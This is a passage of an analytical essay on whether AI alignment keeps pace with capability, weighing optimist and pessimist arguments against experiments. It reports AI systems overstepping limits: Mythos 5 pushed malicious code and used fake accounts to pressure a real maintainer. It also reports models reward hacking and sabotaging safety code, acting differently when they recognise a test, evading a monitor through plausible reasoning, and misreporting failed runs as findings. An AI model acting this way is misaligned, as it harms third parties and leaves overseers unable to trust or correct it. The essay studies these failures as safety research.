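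Training usually restrains the policy with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In Dong and colleagues' formula, the best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ · e^(r/η), where π₀ is the answer's probability under the starting model, r is its score from the reward model, and η is the strength of the penalty. If η is 0.1 and the reward model overrates one answer by a single point, that answer becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times likelier relative to the others than it should be. Policies do move far from the starting model in practice. In one Anthropic training run that Dong and colleagues cite, trained policies gave their answers, on average, more than e^25 (about 72 billion) times the starting model's probability.

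Collecting new judgements as the policy changes reduces the problem, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the improvement levelled off after three rounds. Better judgement also does not always produce a better policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that more accurate reward models were not necessarily more effective at training a small language model. Millidge's arguments are about judgement and do not explain how good judgement comes to govern conduct.

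### Alignment before dangerous capability

Pope and Belrose try to supply that step in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Pope said in Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* (2024) that he worries more about what people will do with AI, such as imposing censorship.

Pope and Belrose begin by comparing training a network with raising a child. Developers can adjust every parameter directly towards the behaviour they want, whereas parents can only reward, punish and set an example, without seeing or adjusting the connections in a child's brain. Pope and Belrose call AI systems "white boxes" because developers can optimize them directly, even without understanding them. Developers also control what the system receives as input, and they can reset it and repeat an experiment exactly.

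Pope and Belrose infer from this that training would remove a secret plan to kill people, because it would repurpose the circuitry behind the plan for something that improves performance. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* disputes this inference, arguing that an agent with an unrelated goal, like the AI that wanted digits of pi, can get better at scoring well while keeping that goal. This objection seems right wherever the same planning ability produces both the good score and the later betrayal. Pope and Belrose's inference depends on the assumption that the hidden goal hurts performance during training.

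The essay's other main premise is that values are easy to learn. Human writing is full of them, and language models can already assess the morality of complicated actions. Pope made a related point in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, where he argued against the comparison with evolution. Pope and Belrose add that values can't be very complex, since nearly everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. Science can become more complex because specialists divide it up. An AI should therefore learn morality before it becomes capable of anything catastrophic, and a moral AI would want to help people keep it moral as it became more powerful.

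Byrnes objects to the comparison with children in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He thinks children grow up kind mostly because of innate drives, and that their parents deserve almost no credit for it. Those drives might fit into a few hundred lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are. Pope and Belrose can answer that a language model doesn't need the drives because it learns from examples of adult values. But then the speed at which children learn is weak evidence about a model that lacks those drives.

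### Knowing and caring

Soares skimmed the essay and responded in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023). He objected that it confused an AI's ability to work out what humans want, which he says nobody disputed, with caring about what they want, which he argues it won't do by default. He again uses birth control as his example. He also imagines an AI that has learned to think like the mathematician John von Neumann. Those habits of thought might lead it to notice that it isn't human and to ask what its own motives are before helping the people who built it.

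Pope answered that Soares had misread the argument, which was about the order in which a system learns concepts and how easily human values, compared with other features, come to drive its decisions. If values are easy both to learn and to connect to decisions, Pope argued, a system that gradually gains capacity will be aligned before it can destroy civilization.

This is a claim about caring, so Soares's distinction doesn't refute it. But as one reader replied, the essay had supported it with examples of moral evaluation. Another reader pointed to research suggesting that further training favours strategies based on the features that are already most accessible in a network. This is the right kind of evidence but not enough, because in CoinRun the goal that was easier to learn was apparently the wrong one. Ease of learning helps alignment only if the intended values are easier to learn than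 any others that earn the same reward.

In a comment on Byrnes's post, AI safety researcher Sam Marks imagines a training setup in which people press a thumbs-up button exactly when they are happy. A model that knows about the button could come to value either the happiness or the button, and Marks sees no clear reason to expect it to value the happiness. If people sometimes approve of answers that only look good, the reward favours looking good, and a natural leaning towards human values may not survive further training. *What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026) argues more strongly that training will favour predicting reward over niceness, and that niceness isn't as simple as it seems. Pope and Belrose assume that training would favour human values.

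How a model behaves is some evidence of whether it cares. A reader of Soares's post observed that GPT-4 does the tasks it is given, and that we would normally take a stranger's help as some sign of concern. That is reasonable, but Soares also expects good behavior in ordinary situations, so good behavior in situations very unlike those in training would be stronger evidence.

### Systems that keep learning

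Even if alignment comes first, the system has to stay aligned as it learns. Byrnes thinks the essay treats the properties of current language models as evidence about future AI, which may work more like a brain and change its own parameters as it thinks. A person can work out something important about string theory while lying in bed, so controlling what a system receives may not give developers much control over what it learns. Developers may test such a system thoroughly, but it will change slightly when it later reads something new. If powerful AI turns out to resemble language models, Byrnes would find many of the optimists' arguments plausible, and many of the pessimists' as well.

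Belrose denied that the argument depends on language models. She said it applies as long as developers align a system by optimizing its parameters directly. They can test the effects of continued learning by letting the system learn in different environments. They can also cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself or restore an earlier version. Continued learning is less stable than ordinary training, but the instability damages capabilities too. Belrose therefore asked for a specific reason to expect it to damage alignment more, and in ways that testing would miss.

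Belrose is right to ask for such a reason. Instability alone is not one, but Yudkowsky's argument about feedback may be. Belrose's remedies depend on developers noticing the change in time. An experiment can cover what a system discovers during the experiment, but not what it would discover years later.

Pope and Belrose expect each generation of controllable AIs to help control the next, up to very high levels of capability. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, accepts this if each generation can make sure the next is aligned in a strong sense. He doesn't think it clearly follows if developers only have safeguards, such as monitoring, that let them get useful work from AIs they can't trust. Those safeguards could fail once AIs take on tasks too difficult for people to oversee. Marks agrees, and says he would need a concrete account of how each generation aligns the next before he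 could accept a risk below 1%.

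## What results from language models show

Soares and Pope disagreed about whether a system that knows what people want will also act on it. In 2023 neither could point to a clear case of a capable model saying one thing when asked and doing another on a long task. A security test that went wrong in July 2026 produced one.

### Knowledge and conduct

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the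 worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The model called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

That might have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the episode in a simulator with no internet connection. They summarized the model's work up to just before it submitted the code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue from this summary for up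 to 50 turns. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but its attack rate did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

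Five of the six other models in the main comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The exception, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

On the pessimists' reading, this is what Soares meant by the difference between knowing and caring. Mythos 5 had the relevant moral knowledge and could state it, but did not act on it. An optimist can answer that a plain prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, which one would not expect if the system had a settled hostile aim. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably trying to finish the task it had been given. That makes the case less sinister, but a goal that training rewarded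 (finishing the task) still carried over to a new situation while another intended goal (staying within bounds) did not.

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often said no and gave bad reasons, so "it knew and did it anyway" is also too simple an explanation. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which plenty of human programmers keep in their projects. In 12% it cited the year, 2026, which was the correct year. The researchers catalogued 15 such arguments, and all of them favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Less capable Anthropic models made these errors less often, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated the longer it worked, although it had gained no evidence for this.

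This is a problem for Millidge's claim that judgement generalizes further than action, because here the judgement shifted to fit the action. It is also a problem for monitoring. Anthropic had similar incidents, in which it reports that a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet after Claude's instructions had said it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues say that in one of these incidents, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions, because the model's stated reasoning made them look acceptable.

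All of this evidence comes from one kind of task, and even agents don't always behave badly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested four earlier frontier models working as coding assistants in an AI lab and found no confirmed instances of them sabotaging safety research.

### Optimizing against a judge

Millidge granted that a policy may find the errors in a reward model. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how quickly this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on its labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

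The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. This is overoptimization: pushing a policy so hard towards a reward model's score that true quality drops. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved. When the policy simply draws n answers and keeps the one that scores best, the gain in gold score follows

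R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α measures how useful the reward model is at first and β how fast its errors take over. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the policy gains 1.25 points by d = 2.5 and has lost them all by d = 5. For reinforcement learning the fitted curve is

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

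Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so quality peaked later and higher. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but it did not exploit the reward model any more. Both results are encouraging for optimists, and the second bears on Millidge's worry about policies much stronger than their reward models. But a fivefold increase in size is a small step compared with the one Soares has in mind, and quality still eventually fell in every case. The reward models also had an easier task than they would with human raters, because they learned from gold labels that were correct by definition, whereas Yudkowsky objects that human raters make systematic errors, which a reward model will learn.

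The obvious remedy, collecting new judgements as the policy moves, helps for only about three rounds, as the 2025 work on repeated RLHF found.

### How far trained traits spread

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security hole the assistant didn't mention. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, including dangerous advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave practically no such answers.

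The most informative result is from a control experiment. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the request, so that the user asked for insecure examples to use in a security class. The broad misconduct did not appear, so the code alone doesn't explain it. The original model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would write such code in secret.

Anthropic found the same thing in a more realistic setting. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in some of the company's real coding environments, where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more on tests of other kinds of misconduct. When asked to help with the code for a study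 of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

Ordinary RLHF afterwards made the model behave well on chat-like questions, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Mythos 5 shows a similar gap. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may also have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they can't confirm this without details of how Anthropic trained it. When the researchers in MacDiarmid's experiments told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, it still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%.

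Good behavior can also generalize. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text with varying amounts of writing about AI. Adding documents in which AI systems behave well cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misaligned AI raised it. Later training weakened the effect but didn't remove it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could realign models that narrow training had made misaligned.

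Value-like traits therefore generalize, often much more widely than the people training the model intended. This counts against the view that a model learns only separate habits, and it supports Pope's view that such traits are easy to reach in a network that has read a lot of human writing. But the traits that spread may not be the intended ones. Training on identical code had opposite effects depending on a line in the request, so a developer who overlooks such a line will get the wrong result. A few hundred examples can repair a model, which is encouraging if "further" means needing less training. If it means holding over a wider range of situations, a model's character looks fragile, since a few thousand coding examples can overturn it.

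### Newer models

If alignment keeps pace with capability, each generation of models should behave at least as well as the last on the same test. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges, each with a clearly stated target, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to see why models sometimes held back.

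| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
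| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last two rows have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitudes might well have attacked. OpenAI's attack rates rose from 0% to 7% to 32% as its models became more capable, and Anthropic's rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5. (Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true rate may be higher.) OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as the company's most aligned, but UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that it attacked more often than its predecessors. Both could be true, since a model can behave better on average and worse in one kind of situation, but pessimists worry about failures like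 the ones UK AISI found.

Anthropic's later models are the best evidence on the other side. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, almost never attacked in these challenges. The improvement looks smaller in a different simulation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports an assessment by Anthropic in which severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% of runs to about 30%.

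A second explanation for the fall is that the newer models realize they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of its runs, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it has recognized a test may not behave well elsewhere. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the change.

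One small experiment suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can greatly affect its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a programming task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, to which one sentence was added saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The sentence might also have told the model something useful about what its users wanted, so the drop needn't mean that it behaved better just because it was being watched. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the sentence, but a developer who looked only at tests the model could recognize would have thought the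 improvement was much larger.

A model's suspicions can also distort results in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it may have attacked more freely for that reason, though its instructions prohibited attacking the target. Such a belief is a weak excuse, because Mythos 5 wrongly believed it was in a simulation when it attacked a real person.

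Comparisons between model generations are harder to interpret when the models differ in how well they recognize tests. Suppose a new model is more capable than its predecessor and scores just as well on alignment tests. If it is also better at recognizing tests, its score is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and so of whether alignment has kept pace with capabilities.

### Checkable and uncheckable work

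None of this counts directly against Soares if the sharp left turn has not happened yet. Byrnes's version of the turn gives some idea of what to look for. He describes it as open-ended autonomous learning, which requires a system to tell good ideas from bad ones in fields where it has no external check.

In mathematics, a proof checker can often verify an answer, and a benchmark can compare it with the known one. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and OpenAI says the model had already helped solve long-open problems. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it earned a record mathematics score on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, but trailed Fable 5.1 on programming.

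Models do much less well at research without such a check. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a new training technique that matched one human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that models did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on tasks that require judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return any answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. The mathematicians in Byrnes's locked building would need better discernment than this to make much progress. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2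 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

There are early signs of change. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two of Google's Gemini 4 models are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. But players of a game get feedback on how they are doing. Current models are closer to AlphaZero, which achieved superhuman results where feedback was exact, than to a scientist who has to decide which of several half-formed ideas is worth a year's work. On Byrnes's definition, the disputed condition has been only partly met.

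### What would count as evidence

In 2022, Soares said he would learn little about how hard alignment is from models giving good answers to moral questions. He was right to commit to this view before the results came in. Models have since become good at moral questions, but Mythos 5 shows that this ability can guarantee little about their alignment.

Critics object that if good behaviour before the turn is no evidence about behaviour after it, no observation could count against the theory until it was too late. Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers and so has a stake in the matter, made this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). The objection is fair against the strongest version of the claim, though a theory can be true and still be impossible to test in time. But if Opus 5.5's restraint is little evidence about systems past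 the turn, Soares has to accept that Mythos 5's attack is little evidence too.

Bushnaq's version of the argument is easier to test in today's models because it doesn't depend on a sudden leap. It predicts that skills will recover from flawed training more readily than values do. The right experiment would move a model step by step away from the situations it was trained on, measure its skill and how well it behaves as intended at each step, and allow the same amount of corrective training for each. Järviniemi and colleagues come closest to this. They varied how many facts they gave the model about the maintainer and compared what it said with what it did. But they did not score its performance on the assigned task, so their results can show that its conduct failed but not whether its skill held up better.
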